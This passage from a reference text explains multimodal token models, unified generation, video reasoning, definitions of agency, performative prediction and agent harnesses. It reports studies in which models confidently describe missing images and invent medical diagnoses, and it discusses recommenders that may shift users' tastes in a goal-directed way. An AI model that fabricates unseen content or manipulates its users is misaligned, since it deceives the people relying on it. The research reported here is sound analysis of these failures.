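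Sound works similarly. One common kind of audio tokenizer turns each second of sound, recorded as 24,000 measurements, into 75 groups of eight tokens. Within a group, each token after the first corrects some of the error left by the ones before it. A ten-second voice message then takes 6,000 tokens, although its transcript might need only 40. The extra tokens carry the voice, the accent and the background noise.

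Video needs even more tokens. Eight seconds at 24 frames per second is 192 frames, which at 1,024 tokens each would come to 196,608 tokens. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so video tokenizers usually compress several frames together. Emu3 (2024) used next-token prediction for text, images and video.

Processing the modalities separately can help even when they share a vocabulary. Lin and colleagues changed Chameleon's design so that text and image tokens went through different groups of subnetworks but still shared the layers that relate tokens to one another. A version with four subnetworks for text and four for images needed 3.7 times less computation than an ordinary network to reach the same training loss. A version in which text and image tokens shared all eight subnetworks needed 3 times less.

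### Two training losses in one network

Another approach keeps diffusion for images and next-token prediction for text, and trains one network on both. Transfusion, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, adds the two losses from the previous section:

loss = L_text + λ · L_image

L_text is the cross-entropy loss on text tokens, L_image is the squared error of the noise estimate, and λ sets the weight of the image loss. The network writes text one token at a time until it produces a start-of-image marker. The program then inserts random noise, and the same network removes it step by step before the text continues. Images remain lists of continuous numbers, so this method doesn't need a fixed list of image tokens.

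Later designs have partly moved away from sharing. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), early unified models often used the same representation of an image for answering questions and for drawing, while many later ones use a separate representation for each. Answering questions depends mostly on what the picture shows, which networks like CLIP capture well. Drawing also needs visual details that such networks tend to drop. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, released in June 2026, handles text, images, video, sound and robot actions, but it has one transformer for next-token prediction and another for diffusion. "One model" can therefore mean anything from a single set of weights to several networks trained to work together.

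### Whether answering and drawing use the same knowledge

If a model has a single store of knowledge, it should be able to draw using the same facts it uses in written answers. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) reported that models could outperform people at producing text and images but did worse than people at answering questions about the same kind of content. For images, however, the study used one model to draw and others to answer, so a mismatch was unsurprising.

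Unified models allow a fairer test. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. One type of question shows the model three ducks and two birds, and the model has to swap the numbers by writing "two ducks and three birds" or drawing them. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, all from 2025.

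| Model | Knowledge: in words | Knowledge: as a picture | Knowledge: both | Reasoning: in words | Reasoning: as a picture | Reasoning: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 35.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 87.8 | 36.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 56.1 | 51.0 |

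These models mostly answered better than they drew, which is the opposite of the gap in *The Generative AI Paradox*. The results don't contradict each other, because *The Generative AI Paradox* compared models with people. But a lower score for drawing doesn't prove that the knowledge is separate, since someone may know exactly what a novelist looks like and still be unable to draw her.

Gemini answered 12.8% of the reasoning questions correctly in both words and pictures, below the roughly 19% expected if success in one had nothing to do with success in the other (0.613 × 0.305). This is hard to explain if it worked out each answer once and then either wrote or drew it. GPT-Image-1 got 51% right both ways, above the expected 41% or so.

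These figures call for some caution. For one model not in the table, the paper reports a share of reasoning questions answered correctly in both text and pictures that is larger than the share answered correctly in pictures, which is impossible. One of the paper's captions also attributes the "GPT family" text answers to GPT-5-mini and the pictures to GPT-Image-1, so the GPT row may describe two models.

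Wang and colleagues also tested the idea directly by changing what three open models had learned. They built about 100 examples, some deliberately mislabelled, such as a microwave oven called a rice cooker, and trained each model either to describe the pictures or to draw them. Each kind of training greatly improved the task it covered but left the other nearly unchanged. When the researchers added new facts instead of changing old ones, a little carried over to the other task. This experiment is better evidence of separate knowledge than the test scores, though brief extra training on 100 examples may not show how knowledge spreads when a model first learns from billions of images.

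The separation may be partly due to how the models are designed. *GIR-Bench* (2025) points out that many unified models connect a capable language model to a separate image generator through a small interface, so much of the language model's reasoning may never reach the generator. It also cites a lack of training data showing pictures at intermediate stages of solving a problem as a cause.

### Questions about missing images

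A model that correctly answers questions about pictures may not be using the pictures. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) traces this concern to Goyal and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that early systems relied more on the wording of the question than on the image. The usual check is to ask the same questions without the images, which *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes as a way to isolate how much a model gets from the wording alone.

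*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave this test to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six well-known benchmarks, without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 61.5% of 1,042 questions about microscope images when it had the images and 43.8% when it didn't, so it kept 71% of its normal accuracy.

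That percentage includes lucky guesses. The microscope questions have five options, so random choice would get 20% right. GPT-5.1 scored 23.8 points above that level without the images and 41.5 points above it with them, so it kept 57% of its above-chance score when the images were removed. Correcting for guessing matters more for one of the radiology benchmarks, where every question has a yes-or-no answer and random choice would get about half right.

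Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. This shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the wording and structure of the questions. It doesn't show that the multimodal models ignored the X-rays, because they hadn't had the same training in the benchmark's patterns.

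The researchers then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the microscope questions, on which Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 23.2%. The filtering itself causes part of this drop. If three models each picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, so the filter also removes many questions that require the image. It keeps only those on which guesses from the text fail. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

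They don't claim that models never use images, and other tests show that models often do. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing the images barely changed accuracy on some tasks but lowered it by up to 60 percentage points on others. *Chimera* (2025) found that larger models relied slightly less on cues in the text. A model might also use an image to answer a question and still give the same answer without it, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats matching answers only as an indirect sign.

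The more practical problem is that models often describe images they never received. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that referred to a picture and sent them without one. The models they tested confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90–100% of the time when the prompt included instructions typical of benchmark tests. Gemini 3 Pro often named serious conditions, including heart attacks and skin cancer, when asked for diagnoses from medical images that didn't exist. If the photograph of the taxi receipt failed to upload, an expense agent built on such a model might enter an invented fare instead of asking for the picture again.

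### Solving problems by generating video

To continue a video convincingly, a model has to represent what objects are, how they move and what is hidden behind them. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's Veo 3 could use such knowledge for tasks it hadn't specifically learned. They gave it a starting image and an instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze to a green one, and had it generate an eight-second video.

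The study covered 18,384 videos. The researchers judged results on 62 tasks by eye and scored seven tasks more systematically. On 5-by-5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Veo 3's best of ten attempts at finding the edges of objects scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the leading specialised model. It completed visual analogies involving a change of colour or size, but did worse than chance on those involving reflection or rotation.

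The 78% maze result allows ten tries. If every try had the same chance of success, a chance of about one in seven would be enough to reach that figure. A user who doesn't already know the solution also needs some way to tell which video is right. Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. That explanation is less likely for the mazes, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve them from the image alone.

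Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, were less favourable, concluding that video models can't yet reason reliably on their own. They tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, with six videos for each problem. The model could follow short, simple paths and keep track of large, distinct objects. It usually failed on long routes with many branches, and it sometimes couldn't find small objects even with hints about where they were. These results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues, and the disagreement is mainly about whether occasional or dependable success matters more. Wiedemer and colleagues counted even one success in 12 attempts as a sign of ability.

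A good-looking video can also hide bad reasoning. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, a model's final answers can improve while the frames leading up to them remain inconsistent or show things that shouldn't be there. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) scores visual quality separately from the correctness of the result, and gave Sora 2 Pro 85.5% for the visual quality of its videos on reasoning tasks.

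Wiedemer and colleagues compared the sequence of frames to the steps a language model writes out as it works through a problem. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that the important steps are instead those of the diffusion process, which revises all the frames together. They looked at partly denoised videos from open models. Early versions of a maze video often showed a robot taking two routes at once, and one route faded as the noise disappeared. They saw several candidate solutions at once in 72% of 200 examples.

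They then used random noise to replace either all the frames at one denoising step or one frame at every step. Replacing all the frames cut the score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame did much less damage. This supports their view, but the comparison is uneven because noise in every frame wipes out all the progress so far, while the model can restore a single frame from its neighbours. They also didn't test Veo.

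The order of frames may still matter on longer problems. *ViDecide* (2026) reports that two video models given extra reasoning training solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of a multi-step test. Its own method generates one frame at a time, each based on the earlier ones, and solved 77.9% of a set of puzzles about connecting coloured dots. When a model generated all the frames together, most of its failures began with a move that broke the rules. That comparison comes from the developers of the method that did better, but it fits the failures Guo and colleagues saw on long routes.

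### Generating worlds that respond to actions

A world model generates video that responds to actions. It models p(next frame | earlier frames, action), whereas an ordinary video generator models p(next frame | earlier frames) and produces a clip that the user can't act in. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a scene from a written description at 24 frames per second while the user moves around in it. In February 2026, Waymo adapted Genie 3 to simulate events that its driverless taxis rarely encounter, such as tornadoes, along with the readings that the cars' laser sensors would produce.

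Some world models, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, predict an embedding of what comes next instead of generating pictures, so they don't have to predict details such as the exact position of every leaf. Predicting physical events remains hard with either approach. In one of Meta's tests, a model sees two videos that are the same until one breaks a law of physics, and has to identify the one that does. People score close to 100%, but V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance under many of the test's conditions.

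### What developers disclose about current models

By late 2026, even small commercial models accepted several modalities. Meta claimed in its announcement of Muse Ember, its smallest model, that it has "native understanding of text, images, audio and video" (ETV Bharat, *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding*, 2026). The outputs Meta emphasises, tool calls and code, are both text.

"Native" has no agreed technical definition, but it usually means that the model processes the recording or picture itself rather than another model's transcript or description of it. From Meta's claim alone, readers can't tell whether one network learned from all four modalities together or engineers attached separate encoders to a language model. They also can't tell how many tokens a minute of sound or video takes up, or how much detail is lost in the conversion. Researchers can check these details directly in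 open models such as Cosmos 3, whose developers publish their designs and weights. With a closed product, they have to infer them from its behaviour, which is difficult because a single network and a well-built router can behave in much the same way.

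## What makes a system an agent

An agent has to act, while a model can handle text, images and sound and still only answer questions. Researchers have never agreed on what else an agent needs. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that Wooldridge and Jennings were already complaining in 1995 about the lack of a universally accepted definition.

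### Three definitions and a thermostat

A simple thermostat uses a thermometer and a switch to turn the heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above 21. Three well-known definitions of an agent classify this thermostat differently.

The broadest definition comes from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which counts something as an agent if one can describe it as having sensors that take in its surroundings and effectors that act on them. A thermostat qualifies because its thermometer is a sensor and its switch is an effector. Nearly any program qualifies too. Even the expense scorer does, if one views the claim as what it perceives and the score as its action.

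To distinguish agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it senses later. This excludes the scorer, because its score for one claim normally has no effect on the next claim it receives. The thermostat does warm the air it later measures, but it's unclear whether it has its own agenda, since the household chose the temperature. The submitter similarly gets its goal from the employee. Neither is an agent if an agenda has to originate in the system, but both are if it's enough to work towards a goal without further instructions.

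Shavit and colleagues (2023) define agentic AI systems as those whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet the last condition because its manufacturer decided exactly when it would switch. A thermostat that learned when the household gets up and used this to decide when to start heating would come closer. The condition is vague, though, because programmers write every rule that a traditional chess program follows but can't say in advance which moves it will play.

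### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared these three definitions with four others and drew out four properties, each graded on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how complicated the system's goals are, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. The autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. In the table, the principal is the person or group that directs the system.

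| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically, and the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
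| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | A complex goal, broken into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every cognitive task that people do |

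Efficacy depends on how much the system can change its environment and on what kind of environment it is, two factors that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine in a matrix. A simulated environment, such as a computer game, is contained, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, the system moves or alters objects itself.

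| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained (small, local, temporary effects) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate (substantial, lasting effects) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive (can reshape most of the environment) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A robot with a few harmless movements therefore gets the same score as an adviser whose recommendations have lasting effects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as a rough guide to risk before deployment. For a more exact measure of impact, they suggest empowerment, which quantifies Franklin and Graesser's condition about later sensing. Empowerment is roughly how strongly a system's actions can influence what it senses later, on a scale from 0 to 1. Impact would count as constrained below 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67.

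### Profiles of seven systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used the scales to profile four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, which only converses; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as control of a web browser; and Waymo's driverless car. The last three rows of the table apply the same scales to the expense systems described in the first section.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
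|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Scorer | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Drafter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Submitter | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The scorer gets 0 for goal complexity because it computes a number without pursuing a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't count a system without a goal as an agent, whatever its other scores. The drafter has one simple goal and depends on the employee for everything else. The submitter scores 4 for autonomy because it completes an ordinary claim alone. It would score 3 if it had to wait before the last click.

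The profiles show why a single scale from "tool" to "agent" would be misleading. Waymo's car acts more independently than ChatGPT-3.5 and has far more direct effects, but it can do fewer kinds of task. Each profile describes a whole product, not the model inside it. The drafter and the submitter could use the same language model, and giving either product new tools would change its scores without retraining the model.

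Some of the scores are debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 for goal complexity, which requires breaking a goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that it lacks the reasoning to do this when a request is complex enough. The efficacy matrix also lacks a category for software that acts directly. When the submitter files a claim, no person turns its output into an effect, so the environment isn't mediated, but the submitter doesn't handle any objects either. Claude is hard to place for the same reason, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it as mainly working in a mediated environment while also affecting the world more directly through software. The submitter's 3 follows their score for Claude. A matrix with a separate column for such software might rate both higher, because a payment can be as hard to reverse as a physical movement.

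### Explaining behaviour by a goal or by a mechanism

Scales like these rely on someone's judgement that a system has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tries to calculate whether it has one from its behaviour. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and explaining it by the intentional stance, which treats the system as if it chose its actions rationally in light of beliefs and desires. Newton's laws are the better explanation for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola.

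Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs explains it better, and an agent if a goal does. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

P(actions | agent) is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over possible goals, assuming the system usually takes one of the best actions for its goal and occasionally makes a mistake. P(actions | device) is a similar average over possible rules.

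The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it. There were 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so about 3 × 10¹⁴ rules were possible. Under the agent explanation, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When it went straight to a balloon, its moves had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ under the agent explanation and 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ under the device explanation, which made it an agent with a probability of 99.9%. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent. One that ran in circles was almost certainly a device. Random moves fitted both explanations poorly, but they fitted the device explanation better, giving it a probability of 92%.

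A thermostat is a borderline case on this test because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that picks a move from the current position without looking ahead, is more clearly an agent. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal is just to win at Go.

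The test needs only a record of what the system observed and did, so it works on a system whose inner workings are secret. But the observer has to supply the possible goals, the possible rules and a weight for each, and those choices can reverse the result. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the researchers assumed that an agent could have only one goal, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When they allowed agents to change goals, the odds were more than a hundred trillion to one that it was an agent.

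*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two other problems. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, describing its goal is no shorter than describing its behaviour. The test also considers only what a system did, so it may count a lucky result as purposeful. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it has no goal of doing so.

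### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to make a profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price.

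The main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but it slips and ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse should start choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose 75% of the time. These changes in its choices are the evidence that the mouse is an agent.

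A further experiment makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, it was treating its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent. They prove that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation the experimenter sets up, an assumption few real systems fully meet.

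To use this method, the researcher must be able to change how the world responds and let the system find out about the change, so a recording of past behaviour isn't enough. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal. When a person and a robot work towards the same goal, the algorithm merges them into a single agent.

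Whether the thermostat counts as an agent also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count a reinforcement-learning system as an agent while it trains but not once its weights are fixed. AlphaGo's trained policy network, for example, would keep playing for more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less won. It therefore isn't an agent by this test, which conflicts with the result from *Agents and Devices*.

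A system built on a language model can sometimes adapt without retraining. Suppose the finance office swaps two buttons on its portal, so that "Save" now submits a claim, and posts a notice about the change. If the system reads the notice and clicks "Save" to submit a claim, it has changed its behaviour to suit the buttons' new effects, although its weights are the same. By this criterion, the case for calling it an agent is stronger than the case for AlphaGo's policy network, even though AlphaGo beat the best human Go players.

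### Recommenders that change people's tastes

A recommender predicts what each user will like, but users come to like some things because it keeps recommending them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its examples also include traffic forecasts that change which roads people take, and a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. In a related case, people change their features to get a better decision, as the lender's applicants in the first section did when they all started wearing Oxfords.

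In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The model's expected loss on the data that it helps to create is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. Each new model θₜ₊₁ minimises the average loss on data from D(θₜ), the distribution that the previous model produced. If retraining eventually returns the same model, that model is performatively stable. It's the best model for the data it produces, but another model that produces different data might have a lower loss.

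A version of their coin-flip example shows the difference. Suppose a film service has two kinds of user, those who lean towards thrillers (X = 1) and those who don't (X = −1). The model predicts that a user will watch a thriller with probability 0.5 + θX. The actual probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ is the strength of the user's original taste and ε is how much the prediction changes what people watch through the recommendations it leads to. Let μ and ε both be 0.2.

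Without any influence from the model, thriller fans would watch with probability 0.7. The first model learns this and sets θ to 0.2, which raises the actual probability to 0.74. Retraining sets θ to 0.24, which raises the probability to 0.748. Further retraining converges to θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and actual probabilities are both 0.75.

The model with the lowest performative risk has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. It predicts 0.83 for thriller fans, although only 0.77 of them watch. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because its exaggerated predictions push the two groups further apart, which makes them easier to predict. In this example, a system that truly minimised its prediction error would do so partly by changing its users.

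Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the forecast probability of a traffic jam is 0.5 or more, and the road fills when it is lower. If the model is retrained on each outcome, its forecast will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to a broad class of methods that keep updating the model as data arrive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews other approaches, including slowing retraining to prevent large jumps. But a stable model can still be bad. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods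 that seek a stable model reach the highest possible performative risk.

Kenton and colleagues judge whether a recommender is an agent by whether it would choose differently if people's tastes responded differently. Influence alone isn't enough, since a printed traffic forecast can also cause a jam. They examined an earlier proposal to stop recommenders from pushing users towards extreme views by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. The proposal's developers concluded that such a system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But this depends on how the user model was made, Kenton and colleagues point out. If engineers trained it on past clicks, its predictions already reflect how people react to recommendations, and those predictions affect what the recommender chooses. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that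 the system may be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

The criterion may be too broad here. In the film example, if ε were 0.1 instead of 0.2, retraining would settle at θ = 0.22 instead of 0.25. The recommender and its retraining process therefore respond to how strongly predictions influence users, even though no step in the training compares recommendations by their effect on taste. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, with a user's total viewing over a year as the reward, could learn to cultivate tastes that lead to more viewing later. The case for calling it an agent is much stronger, although the two services might look the same from the outside.

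### A user who follows every instruction

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot how to file her claim, then types every amount and clicks every button as it tells her, without checking anything. The portal receives the same entries as it would from the submitter. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, the chatbot still works in a mediated environment because a person carries out each action. They contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes them, but the difference shrinks if the client makes every recommended trade.

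The employee's role does not affect the result of either formal test. The test in *Agents and Devices* uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so it gives the same result whether a person or a program executes the instructions. The test in *Discovering Agents* depends on whether the chatbot would change its instructions if it learned that their effects were different. If the employee reports that a button did something unexpected and the chatbot corrects its next instruction, it is adapting in the same way as the submitter.

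It therefore makes sense to treat the chatbot and the obedient user together as an agent, with the user carrying out the actions. The chatbot alone has less autonomy than the submitter, because the user can stop at any point and nothing happens unless she acts. The protection this provides depends on whether she reads the instructions. If she approves everything automatically, we can infer little about the risk from her presence.

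### A fixed workflow that calls a language model

Many companies use language models inside ordinary programs. For example, a program might collect the receipts that employees e-mail each day, use a language model to extract the date and amount from each one, enter them in an expense claim and submit it every night. Nobody approves the individual claims, so the program has a lot of autonomy. But a programmer set the order of the steps in advance, and the model only supplies the dates and amounts.

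The workflow is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition but does poorly on the stricter tests. Its sequence of actions was fixed in advance, which Shavit and colleagues rule out. If the finance office swapped the buttons on its portal, the program would keep clicking the wrong one, regardless of any notice on the page. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, likewise distinguish AI agents from conventional scripts by the agents' ability to adapt to changing inputs.

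Small changes can move the workflow towards agency. The programmer could let the model choose, once for each receipt, whether to submit a claim, ask for a clearer photograph or pass the receipt to a clerk. If the model also received the result of each action and could keep choosing until it judged the claim complete, the program would be much like the submitter.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents limited to predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. That's reasonable for the order of the steps, which someone can check once, but less so for the values the model fills in. If the model misreads a fare of 18 euros as 81, the program will still submit it.

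### "AI agents" and "agentic AI"

Writers also disagree about the word "agentic". Sapkota and colleagues use "AI agent" for a single system that uses tools to complete a well-defined task, and reserve "agentic AI" for groups of specialised agents that divide a goal between them, communicate and coordinate their work. By this definition, the submitter is an AI agent but not agentic AI. A company would have agentic AI if it used one agent to read receipts, another to fill in the form and a third to answer the finance office, all working on the same claim.

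Sapkota and colleagues argue that single agents and groups of agents need different designs and tests. Groups can fail in ways a single agent can't, for example by working against each other or passing an error from one agent to the next. That is a good reason to have a separate term for groups, but researchers have called them multi-agent systems for decades, as Sapkota and colleagues' own history of the field shows. Reserving "agentic" for groups also has the awkward result that a group of very simple agents is agentic while a single, highly capable agent is not.

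Others treat agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales apply to one system at a time, and Shavit and colleagues' definition of agentic systems doesn't mention groups. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* traces the idea of a spectrum to Wooldridge and Jennings. Their weak notion of agency required autonomy, responsiveness to the environment, initiative and the ability to interact with other agents. Their stronger notion added human-like properties such as knowledge, belief and intention.

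This reference follows the second usage. An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it over several steps to reach a goal. The more fully a system does this, the more agentic it is. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work together.

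## How a generative model is made to act

A language model outputs tokens. To make it an agent that can click, type or move a robot arm, engineers train it to write useful commands and connect it to a harness, a program that carries out those commands.

### Observations, history and policy

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) uses this description for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The computer has a state s. The agent receives an observation o, such as a screenshot, and chooses an action a, such as a click, which changes the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At the end, a reward function R scores the whole run from 0 to 1 on how well it fulfilled the user's instruction.

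"Partially observable" means that a screenshot doesn't show the whole state, as *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) points out. An expense form may look the same whether or not the portal has saved the last entry, and a draft in another browser tab doesn't appear at all. The agent therefore chooses its next action from the history of everything it has observed and done:

h_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_t)

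The policy, π(a_t | h_t, I), gives the probability of each possible action, given this history and the instruction I. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole trajectory is:

P(trajectory) = P(o₀) · π(a₀ | h₀, I) · P(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁, I) · …

A model that writes an essay supplies every factor in the corresponding product, but an agent supplies only the π factors. The rest depend on the portal, the network and the people in the finance office. If the agent clicks "Submit" with probability 0.9 and the portal accepts such claims 80% of the time, the claim goes through with probability 0.72. Even if the agent were certain to click, that probability would rise only to 0.8.

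### Tool calls, reasoning and memory

A language model already gives the probability of new text given earlier text, which is the form a policy needs. Engineers put the instruction and the history in the prompt and have the model write the next action as text. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a set of training environments for computer-use agents, the model uses the computer through one function. It writes the function's name, the kind of action and its details, such as click coordinates, text to type or seconds to wait. The harness executes this tool call and returns a new screenshot.

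The same tokens would do nothing in an ordinary chat window, because no program would execute them. The harness also has to stop the model at the end of each call. Otherwise, the model might continue with the text that usually comes next, such as a description of a successful click that never happened.

Many agents write some reasoning before they act. *EvoCUA* (2026) treats this reasoning, z, as part of the policy:

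π(z, a | h) = π(z | h) · π(a | z, h)

This is the chain rule again. The action comes after the reasoning, so the words in z affect the probability of each click. If the model writes that the hotel invoice is still missing, a click on "Attach file" becomes more likely.

Screenshots take up many tokens, so the harness can't keep all of them in the prompt. EvoCUA keeps the five most recent. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes an agent that keeps up to 20. When the 21st arrives, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a fixed line of text but keeps the reasoning and actions from those steps. Removing ten at once keeps the beginning of the prompt the same for the next nine steps, so the computer running the model can reuse its earlier calculations for that part.

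An agent with this kind of memory can't look at an old screen again, so it has to rely on what it wrote at the time. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds a check on what gets recorded. Before each new step, a model compares the screens from before and after the last action, decides whether anything changed, and updates a running summary, adding the action only if it worked.

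### An expense claim, step by step

The following invented run shows how the submitter from the first section might file a claim. The employee has a hotel invoice for 240 euros and a photograph of a creased taxi receipt.

| Stage | What the model generates | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing yet | Puts the request "File my expenses for Lyon" in the prompt, with a list of the available actions |
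| Screenshot | Nothing yet | Captures the portal's home page and adds it to the prompt |
| Reasoning | "I need a new claim. The button for that is at the top right." | Saves the text in the history |
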